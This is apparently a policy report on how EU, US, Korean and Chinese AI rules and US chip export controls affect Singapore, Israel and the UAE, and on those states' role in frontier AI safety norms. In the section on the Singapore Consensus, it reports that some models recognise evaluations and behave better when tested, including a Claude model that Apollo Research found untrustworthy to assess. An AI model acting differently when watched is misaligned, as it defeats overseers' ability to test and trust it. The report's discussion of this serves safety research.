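| **Local representative** | Required | No AI-specific requirement | Required if the AI revenue counts | Required if the vendor itself decides how to use applicants' data |
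| **Timing** | From 2 December 2027 | From 1 January 2027, unless a court delays it | In force, with fines largely suspended until at least late January 2027 | In force |

In China, the vendor probably does not need to register a tool that only ranks CVs for individual employers, because such a tool has little influence on public opinion. If the vendor added a chatbot that interviewed applicants, it would have to recheck whether the registration and labelling rules apply.

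The vendor can use one technical file for much of this work. If it records how it trained the tool, how it tested for discrimination and when a recruiter should overrule a score, it has most of what it needs for the EU and can reuse large parts in South Korea and Colorado. It still has to write separate notices and track four legal timetables. China differs most from the other markets because the main issue there is the data. The vendor may need to store Chinese CVs in China and train on them separately, which would also help it avoid conflict with EU demands for access.

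Colorado's deadline comes first, but the EU's rules require far more preparation. A vendor that built only for Colorado in 2027 might have to redesign its logging a year later, so it makes sense to plan the software around the EU's requirements from the start.

### One firm that fine-tunes an open model

Many companies in small states download an open model and fine-tune it (train it further on their own data) rather than train a large model from scratch. Under the EU AI Act, they need to know whether fine-tuning makes them the provider of a new general-purpose model.

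The European Commission's guidelines answer with three figures:

- A model normally counts as general-purpose if its developer used more than 10²³ operations to train it and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video.
- Above 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes that the model may pose systemic risk.
- A company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

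These figures still hold. The Commission formally adopted the guidelines in November 2025, according to the Italian law project BioDiritto, and the 2026 amendments did not change the 10²⁵ threshold. MLex reported in April 2026 that experts and EU governments wanted the Commission to update the threshold because dozens of models would soon exceed it. The Commission can do this without amending the Act, but it had not committed to a change.

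Developers commonly estimate training compute with a simple formula:

training operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the short pieces of text it learns from. Suppose a hiring software company starts with an open model that has 8 billion parameters and whose developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens:

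6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ operations

The original is a general-purpose model, but it is well below the threshold for systemic risk. A third of its training compute is 2.4 × 10²³. The company fine-tunes it on 2 billion tokens of CVs and job advertisements:

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10⁹) = 9.6 × 10¹⁹ operations

That is 2,500 times less than the limit. The company would have to train on 5 trillion tokens to reach it.

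A second company adapts a model with 70 billion parameters to Hebrew or Arabic by training it on another 200 billion tokens. This is a much larger project, but it is still only 4% of the limit:

| | Hiring software | Language adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| **Original training compute** | 7.2 × 10²³ | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
| **One-third limit** | 2.4 × 10²³ | 2.1 × 10²⁴ |
| **Compute for the modification** | 9.6 × 10¹⁹ | 8.4 × 10²² |
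| **New provider if the original compute is known?** | No | No |
| **New provider if it is unknown?** | No | Yes |

The last row follows from a fallback rule. If a company neither knows nor can estimate the original training compute, its limit is a third of 10²³, or about 3.3 × 10²². The language project uses two and a half times this limit, so the company would become a provider only because the original developer had published too little about its model. For a model with systemic risk, the fallback is a third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. A company planning a large modification has good reason to choose a model with published training details.

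A company that does become a provider has to document only its own changes and the new training data. The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission can depart from their numerical thresholds in unusual cases. For example, a model that only transcribes interviews is not general-purpose, even if its developer used 10²⁴ operations to train it, because it performs only one kind of task.

If the hiring company stays below the limits, it does not become the provider of a new model, but it is still the provider of a high-risk hiring tool and has all the duties in the earlier table.

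### How companies respond

Many companies build one product to the strictest rules they face. Microsoft similarly extended the main rights in the EU's data protection law to customers worldwide in 2018. This works best for features that are expensive to build twice. A hiring vendor is likely to keep its activity logs in the version it sells in Singapore, since the logs also help its engineers find faults. It is less likely to offer every Singapore applicant the explanation that EU law requires, because each explanation takes staff time.

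Other companies make regional versions of their products. Meta launched its AI assistant in the EU in March 2025 with text chat only, well after its American launch, and blamed the complexity of European regulation. Data protection and competition rules can also cause such delays, not just AI law. Regional versions suit companies with large engineering teams better than small exporters, because each version needs separate maintenance and testing.

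A company can also stay out of a market. Tencent, the Chinese technology group, excludes the EU, the United Kingdom and South Korea from the licences of several of its Hunyuan models. Under the European Commission's guidelines, if a developer clearly excludes the EU and another company sells a product containing the model there anyway, the second company becomes the model's provider. A Singapore start-up that sold a product containing one of these models in Berlin could breach its licence and take on a developer's duties without having seen the model's training records.

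Threats to leave are harder to judge than actual exclusions. The law firm Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* reports that many in the technology industry expected companies to avoid Colorado because of the 2024 act. The warning may have had political influence, but the legislature replaced the act before anyone could tell whether it was accurate.

Moving a company's legal seat does little to avoid AI rules that apply based on where its customers are. An Israeli vendor that reincorporates in Delaware still falls under the EU AI Act when it sells in Berlin. Many Israeli start-ups incorporate in the United States, and the Israel Innovation Authority reported a sharp rise in 2023, but investors, tax and worries about Israel's judicial reform explain this better than AI regulation does. Opening an EU subsidiary can be more useful because, if the subsidiary is the provider, the company no longer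 needs an outside representative. However, it also gives the company an office that European regulators can easily reach.

Most exporters also pass duties on by contract. A hiring vendor might require its model supplier to hand over test results and require employers to keep a human reviewer. A contract can decide who pays if something goes wrong, but it cannot release a provider from its duties to a regulator. The EU's AI Act requires the supplier of a component for a high-risk system to agree in writing on the information it will provide, and the 2026 amendments made breaches of this duty subject to fines. This may help a small vendor when it asks a much larger supplier for documents.

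There is much more evidence about how large companies respond than about how small exporters do. Meta and Microsoft can afford to build separate products, bring legal challenges or stay out of a market for a long time. A company with 80 employees is more likely to build one product, copy contract terms from its customers and delay entering markets where the rules are unclear.

### The Brussels effect

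Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 for the EU's influence on companies and laws elsewhere. The effect is "de facto" when a company follows EU rules worldwide because making one version of a product is cheaper than making several. It is "de jure" when other governments adopt similar laws, sometimes because companies that already comply want their domestic competitors held to the same rules.

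Bradford argues that the de facto effect depends on five conditions. The EU's market must be large enough that companies do not want to lose it. The EU needs the expertise and powers to enforce its rules, and those rules must be stricter than those elsewhere. They must also cover something that cannot easily move away, such as consumers rather than capital. Finally, companies must find it impractical or too expensive to make a separate product for the EU.

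The AI Act meets some of these conditions better than others. The market is large, and a vendor cannot move Berlin's applicants to another country. Enforcement is less certain, because standards and national authorities were late and the EU has called for more staff in the AI Office. The rules are strict as written, but the EU postponed many of them in 2026.

Whether the last condition holds depends on which part of a product a rule affects. A developer normally trains a large model once, so a rule about training data may affect every copy. But the developer can easily show a label or switch off a feature only in Europe. In a 2022 report for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung expected a de facto effect for parts of the EU's rules, especially for large American companies with high-risk products.

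The evidence since then is also mixed. South Korea adopted a law with a special category for AI used in important decisions, much like the EU's, and so did Colorado at first. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, and their safety policies apply to models they sell worldwide. But several of these companies had published safety policies before the code existed, so the EU is not solely responsible for them.

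Evidence against the effect has grown stronger. Colorado repealed its act, and Chee says the repeal was widely seen as a response to industry complaints and a federal order against "onerous" state laws. South Korea has largely suspended its fines. Meta refused to sign the EU's code, and Tencent's licences show that a developer can withhold a model from Europe while releasing it elsewhere. The EU's postponement also gives other governments less reason to copy its law.

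The Brussels effect can be strong in small exporting states such as Israel or Singapore even if it is weak worldwide. For a small exporter, it depends on how many of the firm's customers are in the EU, whatever Colorado or Meta does. An Israeli vendor with half its customers in the EU will probably design its product around EU rules even if no other country adopts them, while one with only 2% there may well leave the EU market.

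### What ISO/IEC 42001 and crosswalks offer

Governments in small states can help companies reuse evidence of compliance across markets, although they cannot change foreign laws. The most widely known tool for this is ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023 on how organisations should manage AI. Its scope includes responsibilities, risk assessment and internal review. Independent auditors can certify companies that follow it.

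An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can save an exporter from answering the same general questions for every customer. However, it covers how a company manages AI, and a well-managed company can still sell a biased hiring tool. It also does not prove compliance with the EU AI Act. Under the Act, a company is legally presumed to comply if it follows a "harmonised standard" that the EU has accepted and listed in its Official Journal. ISO/IEC 42001 is not one of these, and European standards bodies have been drafting a separate quality management standard for the Act. Even the EU's own codes of practice do not create this presumption, according to the EU's amending regulation.

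Singapore also offers crosswalks between AI Verify and other frameworks. In October 2023, IMDA and the American standards agency NIST published a table that matches AI Verify to NIST's framework for managing AI risk. Another crosswalk covers ISO/IEC 42001. If a vendor has recorded in AI Verify who can overrule its hiring tool, for example, it can look up the matching points in the other two frameworks and reuse the record.

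Matching requirements in detail is difficult. Ahmed said that Infosys tried to build an AI model to do it and found that the task "was not easy". A model can quickly produce a general match between three standards, but a company has to compare the individual controls, several levels down, to know whether the same evidence will satisfy each standard. In the transparency example, a table might match the two headings correctly, but the company could still lack the logs it needs.

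A crosswalk from AI Verify to a voluntary American framework mainly saves work, because crosswalks do not supply evidence, set a pass mark where the original framework has none, or oblige a foreign regulator to accept anything. They can also go out of date. A table written for the EU AI Act of 2024, for example, would have needed revision after the 2026 amendments.

The crosswalk can have legal value where a statute refers to one of the frameworks it covers. Colorado's 2024 act would have given a defence to companies that found and fixed a violation while otherwise following NIST's framework or ISO/IEC 42001, but the legislature repealed the act before anyone could use the defence. A Texas law in force since January 2026 has a similar defence for companies that discover a violation through internal review and otherwise follow a recognised framework. A Singapore vendor that sells in Texas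 could use the crosswalk to organise its evidence, but it would still have to show that it had done what NIST recommends.

Mutual recognition goes further, because one government agrees to accept another's tests or certificates. Singapore has such arrangements with Finland, Germany and South Korea for cybersecurity labels on connected devices. They were feasible partly because the labelling schemes have similar technical requirements. At the UN meeting, Costa Rica proposed that governments work towards something similar for AI in stages, starting with shared terms and consistent documents and later recognizing foreign tests and audits.

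The EU AI Act allows testing bodies outside the EU to carry out the assessments it requires if their country has an agreement with the EU. Such an agreement would not help the hiring vendor much, since the vendor can assess its own tool. Of the uses the Act lists as high-risk, only biometric systems, such as facial recognition, currently need a specially designated testing body. An agreement could help an Israeli maker of medical AI more, because it often needs an outside assessment before it can sell its device in the EU.

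## How do American chip controls limit these states' choices?

American export controls affect the computers that companies install at home, whereas foreign AI laws mostly affect companies that sell abroad. Developers train the most advanced AI models on thousands of specialised chips, and Nvidia, an American company, designs most of these chips. The United States can therefore decide who in Singapore, Israel or the UAE may buy them and on what terms, whether or not those states have AI laws.

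### How an export licence works

If a chip is powerful enough and its destination, buyer or intended use is restricted, the seller must apply to the US Commerce Department for a licence. The application names the buyer and explains what the chips are for. The department consults other agencies, then refuses the licence or grants it, with or without conditions.

The controls cover foreign-made chips that depend on American technology, so they apply to Nvidia's chips even though a Taiwanese company makes most of them. They also cover resales, and a Singapore company that sells a server on to a buyer in Malaysia may need its own licence.

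US conditions on chip exports can cover security, customers and reporting. For example, a US government rule on chip sales to China, published in the Federal Register, requires buyers to check their customers' identities and prevent unauthorised remote access. It also caps a product's shipments to China and Macau at half the volume sold for use in the United States.

An American export licence can require the owner of a data centre in Abu Dhabi to admit American officials, who otherwise have no general right to inspect it. The United States can also prosecute sellers and put a foreign buyer on its Entity List, which cuts the buyer off from most American technology. Buying Chinese chips instead is also risky. In May 2025 the Commerce Department warned that using certain Huawei chips could violate American controls, according to the trade briefing *BIS to rescind rule on export controls for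 AI chips*.

### The diffusion rule of January 2025

The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in its last days. The rule offered access to advanced chips to countries and companies that accepted security measures, as the briefing *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI* explains. It divided the world into three tiers:

- The United States and 18 close allies could obtain chips with few limits.
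- Most other countries, including Singapore, Israel and the UAE, faced a national cap.
- China, Russia and other countries under an American arms embargo remained largely shut out.

The cap allowed each country the equivalent of about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips from 2025 to 2027. Small orders did not count towards it, and a country could double it by signing a security agreement with the United States. Large American cloud companies could obtain a separate authorisation to build abroad.

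A country's tier had little to do with its AI laws. New Zealand, which had no AI statute, was in the top tier with South Korea and Taiwan, while Switzerland was in the middle tier. The cap could have become an obstacle for Israel, whose 2026 national programme aims for 100,000 AI processors. That number would have exceeded even a doubled cap if the processors were more powerful than the H100 and Israeli companies owned them all.

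Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the diffusion rule, according to Hogan Lovells' *Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*. On 13 May, after protests from industry and allies, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule and not enforce it. The promised replacement took 18 months, and the rule formally remained in the regulations until November 2026.

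### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026, three days after the Commerce Department released it. It is an "interim final rule", which means it applies immediately but the department can still change it after public comments, due by 19 January 2027. The rule contains two main controls.

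One American control requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, where the Commerce Department sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*).

The second control applies to data centres anywhere in the world that let Chinese companies use chips remotely. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that the department took the view in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that selling computing power over a network was not an export. A data centre in Malaysia could therefore let a Chinese company train a model on chips that nobody could ship to China without a licence.

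Suppliers now need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The same applies to companies whose ultimate parent is based there. To find a chip's score, the department multiplies the trillions of operations it can perform per second by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second:

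1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800 units per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

At 40% of their top speed for 16-bit calculations, which developers commonly use in training, 760 H100s would need about a year to perform 10²⁵ operations, the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The American limit therefore lets Chinese companies run many AI products but not train a leading model quickly.

Operators cannot avoid the limit by dividing the work among connected data centers. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the limit applies to the combined computing power of "linked data centers", meaning sites that share work and data as one system. But a Chinese company might still rent smaller amounts from several unconnected operators.

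The table applies the two controls to some simple cases in Singapore.

| Case | New licence needed? |
|---|---|
| **A Singapore company buys advanced chips for its own data centre** | Yes |
| **An American cloud company buys the same chips for its Singapore data centre** | No, if the exporter files monthly reports |
| **A data centre gives a Chinese AI developer access to 2,000 H100s** | Yes, even if the data centre's owner is American |
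| **A data centre gives that developer 500 H100s and has no other Chinese customers** | No |
| **A Chinese online shop uses 2,000 H100s to recommend products** | No, because commercial recommendation systems are exempt |
| **A Singapore-owned start-up rents chips to train a hiring tool** | No |

Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. The department may also penalise countries that tolerate evasion, for example by restricting imports from them or downgrading their status under export law. Singapore's government therefore has reason to supervise data centres more closely, even though the licence duties fall on companies.

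### Singapore's response and the Megaspeed investigation

Singapore responded within hours. Its digital and trade ministries said they were studying the rule, speaking to affected companies and discussing with American officials how to "facilitate trusted access for Singapore companies" (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*). Josephine Teo, the digital minister, raised the matter with the US deputy secretary of state, Christopher Landau. She also pointed out that Singapore hosts about 6,000 American firms (Stan, 2026, *Singapore presses US on new AI chip export rules*).

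The exemption for American companies lets Amazon, Microsoft and Google keep expanding their data centres in Singapore without individual licences, while a local competitor has to wait for permission and may not get it. Singapore start-ups can still rent chips from the American companies, so the country keeps its access to computing power. But it becomes more dependent on foreign owners, and its own data centre companies are at a disadvantage in their home market.

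The rule followed a scandal over Megaspeed International, a Singapore cloud company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and built data centres across South-East Asia. *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026) reports allegations that Megaspeed channelled more than $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips to Chinese companies through its subsidiaries. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it is cooperating with American inspections.

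Reports about Megaspeed cover two kinds of conduct. Renting chips to Chinese companies was generally considered lawful before November 2026, although Morrison Foerster calls the new rule's claims about earlier arrangements "contestable". Sending chips to China without a licence was already illegal. Indonesian officials who inspected a Megaspeed subsidiary found unused server racks with no chips in them. This suggests nobody had installed the chips there, but it does not show where they went.

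Singapore is conducting its own investigation into whether companies lied to suppliers, including the American server maker Super Micro, about where servers were going. Singapore enforces export controls agreed by the United Nations, but its government has said that it has no legal duty to enforce controls that another country imposes alone. It can still prosecute companies for lying to suppliers, because that is fraud under Singapore law. The home affairs ministry has complained that American agencies gave it little help despite repeated requests.

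Washington politics may also explain the timing. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had put off adding Singapore to the list several times, according to Stan. *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, describes a department under pressure after reports that it had overlooked chip smuggling. Singapore therefore cannot be sure that better enforcement of its own would have prevented the rule or would now get it lifted.

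### What the UAE agreed to in return for chips

The UAE has needed American licences for advanced chips since 2023, mainly because the United States worries about its ties with China. G42 began to address those concerns before the current agreements by removing Chinese equipment and selling its Chinese investments. In 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 under security terms that both governments supported.

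On 15 May 2025, two days after the Trump administration dropped the diffusion rule, the United States and the UAE announced an AI partnership and a 5-gigawatt data centre campus in Abu Dhabi. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the UAE promised strict measures against diversion and agreed to work with the United States on checking customers. The campus's computing power is reserved for large American cloud companies and other approved providers, so the UAE, which provides the land and electricity, cannot freely choose the customers.

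The UAE also accepted political and commercial terms, agreeing to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centres, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Chip deliveries were then delayed while officials settled the UAE's investment commitments, as Middle East AI News' *US approves billions in Nvidia UAE sales* describes.

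In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, or the equivalent, if it met security and reporting requirements. Microsoft has separate licences for its own data centres in the UAE. By May 2026 the first batch of chips for the campus had arrived, according to a statement from the UAE's embassy in Washington quoted in Wccftech's *200MW of US-UAE’s Jointly Planned 5GW AI Campus Is Coming Online Soon*. The embassy did not say how many.

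G42's approval for 35,000 chips covers only part of what the campus needs. The campus's first phase is Stargate UAE, a $30 billion, 1-gigawatt project with OpenAI, Oracle and other partners. The Times of Israel's *Stargate UAE AI datacenter to begin operation in 2026* cites an industry estimate that a server with 72 GB300 chips uses about 140 kilowatts. At that rate, the project's first 200 megawatts could power roughly 100,000 chips, and 35,000 chips would use about 68 megawatts, a third of that capacity. G42 or its American partners need further approvals to fill the rest, so the United States keeps influence over the project.

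The project is also running late. In December 2025 the head of Mubadala, one of G42's owners, expected the first 200 megawatts to be ready in the third quarter of 2026 (The National's *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (2025)). In December 2026, G42's data centre company, Khazna, had finished the two buildings but was only starting to test the power, cooling and other systems before normal operation, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*.

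War may change the rest of the plan for Stargate UAE. Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE in March 2026, and in April Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a potential target. Six people told Reuters that officials were revising the project. Four of them expected data centres to be spread across the country instead of built on a single site, and some could go underground. G42 said work was progressing as planned. If the data centres are spread out, G42 will have more locations to protect from both chip theft and missiles.

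### Israel and Pax Silica

Israel has easier access to American chips than the UAE and, since November 2026, probably easier access than Singapore. Israel is not among the five countries in the new rule, but the rule also restores older licence requirements for several groups of countries, one of which includes both Israel and the UAE. The 2023 version of those requirements exempted Israel because it was also on an American list of closer partners, which did not include the UAE. Unless the restored version drops this exemption, an Israeli company can buy advanced chips for use in Israel without a licence.

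The remote-access control applies in Israel as it does everywhere else, so an Israeli data centre would need a licence to rent 2,000 H100s to a Chinese developer. This matters little to most Israeli AI companies because they sell mainly to Western customers. A lack of money has hindered Israel's computing plans more than the need for American permission.

Israel also belongs to Pax Silica, a group the United States launched in December 2025 to secure the AI supply chain, from minerals to chips and data centres. Its members promise to cooperate on investment and protect sensitive technology from countries they consider a threat. Israel and Singapore were among the first to sign its declaration, and the UAE joined in January 2026.

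The declaration is soft law between governments, and it does not guarantee its members access to chips. Singapore had been a member for almost a year when the United States imposed the new licence requirement. Membership may help a government argue its case in Washington, but American officials still decide on each licence.

### Are these the strictest AI rules the three states face?

American chip controls probably constrain a company that owns a large data centre more than foreign AI laws do. The Emirati company G42 needs permission to buy chips and must accept limits on its customers. If it breaks these conditions, it could lose its supply and be left with a $30 billion project it cannot fill, whereas a company that breaches the EU's duties for high-risk AI risks a fine. The UAE also changed its relations with China to get the chips, and no foreign AI statute has required a comparable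 change.

The claim is much weaker for companies that only write software. A Singapore vendor that trains its hiring tool on rented chips will normally never apply for an American licence. The EU AI Act, employment law and privacy law affect its product far more. A bank likewise cares more about its supervisor's expectations than about who owns the chips behind its credit model.

A more basic objection is that chip controls protect American security rather than make AI systems safer, so they are not really AI rules. The text of the November rule largely supports this. The department wants to stop rival states from using American computing power for weapons, espionage and cyberattacks. It exempts recommendation systems because they pose no such threat, although they can still harm the people who use them. It also exempts chips going to American companies in Singapore from the country licence,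 regardless of how those companies test their models. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. The UAE's promise to invest in American data centres has even less to do with safety.

Some licence conditions could reduce risks from AI. A data centre that checks its customers may keep a criminal group from renting enough chips to develop hacking tools, and strong security makes it harder to steal a model. But these conditions cover who the customer is and how well the site is protected, not how the model behaves. An approved customer could use licensed chips to train a dangerous model or run a biased hiring tool without breaking the chip rules.

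American chip controls limit which customers the three states' data centres can serve, which chips they can use and how closely they can work with China. The governments remain free to pass an AI statute or go without one. Even if Singapore adopted the EU AI Act word for word, its companies would still need American licences. But the controls may push Singapore towards some binding rules. To get its companies the same access as American ones, it will probably have to show that its data centres check who their customers are, and voluntary guidance may not convince Washington.

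## Do these states influence safety norms for frontier AI?

The US government can change what a company in Singapore or Abu Dhabi does by refusing an export licence for chips. Influence in the other direction is harder to find. American and Chinese companies build nearly all frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time). Singapore, Israel and the UAE have little legal power over these companies, but can still try to shape the norms they follow.

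A safety norm is a shared expectation about how developers or governments should behave, whether or not a law enforces it. In September 2026 Tan Kiat How, the Singapore minister of state, named three areas where countries could agree even if they regulate AI differently, according to Lee (2026), in *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting*:

- **Testing.** Governments and developers need credible ways to find out what a model can do, especially whether it can help with cyberattacks or biological research. The stricter form of this norm requires the tests before release.
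- **Thresholds.** Extra safeguards should apply once tests show that a model has a dangerous capability. Some developers have gone further and promised to stop if they cannot make a model safe enough.
- **Incident reporting.** Countries should share information about serious failures so that others can avoid them.

A small state has influenced a safety norm for frontier AI if it has caused a developer or a large state to act differently. A statement of support does not meet this test. By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had said it backed Singapore's call for transparency about AI incidents, according to a headline in *Rules governing tech can't be monopolised by a handful of powerful states* (Chee, 2026). But *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (AsiaOne, 2026) records that on 16 September OpenAI announced its own system for tracking and disclosing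 misaligned behaviour. That was about four weeks before K Shanmugam, the coordinating minister for national security, publicly asked companies for full transparency, so OpenAI's support shows agreement more than influence.

### Convening: the Singapore Consensus

Singapore's best-known contribution is the *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a list of priorities for technical research on AI safety. It came out of a meeting that Singapore hosted on 26 April 2025 for more than 100 scientists, company researchers and officials. Eight scientists from North America, China and Singapore prepared a draft, the participants commented on it in several rounds, and the writers kept the points that had broad support. A second meeting in May 2026 led to an update in July, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), whose lead writers included Stephen Casper and Sören Mindermann.

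| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Countries represented** | 11 | 13 |
| **Large Western developers** | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| **Chinese participants** | Mainly universities and research institutes | Also Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei |
| **Emirati participants** | None | One, from G42 |
| **Research areas** | Risk assessment, development and control | The same three, plus societal resilience |
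| **AI agents** | Part of the general agenda | A separate report with ten principles |

The most important change in attendance is the arrival of large Chinese companies, because they build models and can act on the agenda themselves. Officials from the British, Japanese and South Korean safety institutes attended both meetings, as did the EU's AI Office. Neither attendance list includes anyone from a US federal agency. All the contributors spoke as individuals, so an OpenAI researcher's name on the report does not commit OpenAI to anything.

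Rival companies and countries can agree on such a list because it concentrates on "areas of mutual interest", meaning research that a developer can share without losing much of its competitive advantage. Methods for measuring risk fit this description well, unlike the details of how a company trains its best model. The 2025 report compares these areas to aviation safety, where Boeing and Airbus exchange information although they compete for the same customers.

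In the 2026 version, Casper and Mindermann made societal resilience a separate area because growing numbers of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough. They also gave more weight to models that undermine human control and to openly available models, which they estimated were 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. Some models now recognise when they are being tested and may behave better as a result, which would make testing before release less reliable. Apollo Research, a safety organisation, saw one of Anthropic's Claude models recognise tests so often that Apollo could not treat its results as reliable evidence of the model's alignment.

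According to IMDA's *International Scientific Exchange 2026*, the meetings were meant to attract more money to safety research. There is little sign that they have. The report still finds that investment in AI's capabilities is outpacing work on safety, and no funder or laboratory is known to have changed its budget to match the research agenda in the 2025 Consensus. Other researchers do read and use the agenda. For example, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites it together with a Chinese framework for managing frontier risks.

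The separate report on agents shows how influence can run from developers to Singapore. Its ten principles include giving an agent as few powers as possible and ensuring that a person can interrupt it. The principles draw on what leading developers already do, so the report may spread good practice to smaller companies without changing the leaders' own behaviour. Casper and Mindermann also concede that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives to use them, which a scientific meeting cannot supply.

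The Consensus may have had more effect on Singapore, its host. The July report listed shared incident reporting as a priority in several fields, and in October Singapore's prime minister proposed an international pilot for such reporting. But the summer's incidents could have prompted the same proposal.

### Testing: the safety institute and its partners

Singapore's AI Safety Institute (AISI) at Nanyang Technological University grew out of the Digital Trust Centre, which the government launched in 2022 with S$50 million and designated as the country's AISI in 2024. The institute lets Singapore contribute evidence as well as opinions to discussions of safety norms.

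In November 2024, Singapore's AI safety institute became one of the ten founding members of an international network of such institutes, alongside those of the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and others. Israel and the UAE were not founding members. Singapore also agreed that month to work more closely with Britain on safety research, as MDDI's *New Singapore UK Agreement to Strengthen Global AI Safety and Governance* describes. In a joint test of AI agents that the network published in July 2025, Singapore led the part on data leaks and fraud, and Britain led the part on cybersecurity.

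The network's change of name shows that Britain and the United States have more influence within it than Singapore does. The British institute replaced "safety" with "security" in its name in early 2025, and the American one dropped "safety" a few months later. The network dropped the word in December 2025 and now describes its work as measurement, evaluation and science, although Singapore kept "safety" in the name of its own institute.

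The institute's most distinctive recent work is a joint test with its South Korean counterpart. The two institutes gave AI agents 12 realistic tasks in areas such as customer service and office work, according to Singapore AISI's page for the 2026 Singapore Consensus. Each task required several steps and gave the agent access to sensitive information. The testers judged separately whether the agent finished the task and whether it handled the data properly.

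Agents sometimes answered correctly but failed to protect other people's information. For example, an agent might correctly tell a customer where her parcel is but include another customer's address from the same file. This agent would pass a test that checks only the answer, and a company that relied on the test would release it.

Twelve tasks are enough to show that this can happen, but too few to show how often. Even if an agent handled the data properly in all 12, its true failure rate on similar tasks could be as high as 22%:

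1 − 0.05^(1/12) ≈ 0.22

This is the highest failure rate at which an agent would still have a 5% chance of passing every task, assuming the tasks were chosen at random and attempted once each. A developer deciding whether to release an agent to millions of customers would need far more tests.

Any developer can easily copy the method, so it can spread even if Singapore has no power to impose it. Microsoft has shown interest in such skills. *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI* (Lee, 2026) reports that the company agreed in June 2026 to work with IMDA on ways to test models, including how safely they work in different languages. It is not known whether any leading developer has changed its pre-release tests because of the work with South Korea.

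### Access to models: the case of Mythos

A safety institute needs the developer's permission to test a model before release. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software. The company gave only selected partners access to the model, and Singapore was not among them.

Several members of Parliament asked about Mythos in early May. MDDI (2026) replied on 5 May that the government had no access to the model and knew of no local bank that did. "Without direct access, we cannot test the model ourselves," it said. The government was instead relying on published evaluations, intelligence about attacks, its contacts with AI companies, and partners who did have access. MDDI added that the government did not assume it would always get early access to frontier models.

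MDDI argued that the lack of access to Mythos mattered less than it seemed, because the model continued an existing trend, OpenAI's more widely available GPT-5.5 had comparable abilities, and openly available models would probably catch up within months. If so, Singapore mainly faces a delay, since it can eventually test an equally capable model itself. But a warning is most useful during those months, because a partner with early access can repair its software before attackers obtain similar tools, while everyone else has to guess which parts are vulnerable.

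The government had no say over the model, so it turned to the organisations it regulates. On the day of the reply, the Cyber Security Agency was to write to the boards of companies that run critical infrastructure and tell them to review their defences. A small state can do this well, but it is adapting to a foreign developer's decision.

Singapore has since tried to improve its position. In June, it and Microsoft agreed to explore access to frontier models. Microsoft sells such models through its cloud service, including some built by other companies. On 14 October, Anthropic signed an agreement with the ministry. Telecompaper's *Anthropic opens Singapore office and agrees AI cooperation with govt* reports that it includes technical exchanges on testing standards and incident response. However, Koh's (2026) *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models for safety* quotes Anthropic's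 regional head of policy as saying that Singapore still gets no priority access to unreleased models. Organisations there, like those elsewhere, can apply to a programme for verified cybersecurity users.

Singapore seems to be one of several governments with which Anthropic cooperates on roughly similar terms. In its agreement with Australia, Anthropic promised to share findings about new capabilities and risks and to take part in joint evaluations. Anthropic also signed a memorandum with Japan's AI Safety Institute. Its agreement with South Korea covers Korean-language testing and information about cyber threats, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic and South Korea partner on AI safety and cybersecurity*.

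Financial ties have not obviously given Singapore more influence over safety norms. GIC, its sovereign wealth fund, led a $30 billion funding round for Anthropic in February 2026, two months before the company limited access to Mythos. GIC invests for financial return, and there is no public sign that it has asked for safety measures. OpenAI has committed more than S$300 million to Singapore's AI industry, according to MDDI. Such commitments bring the government closer to a developer but also give it something to lose in a dispute.

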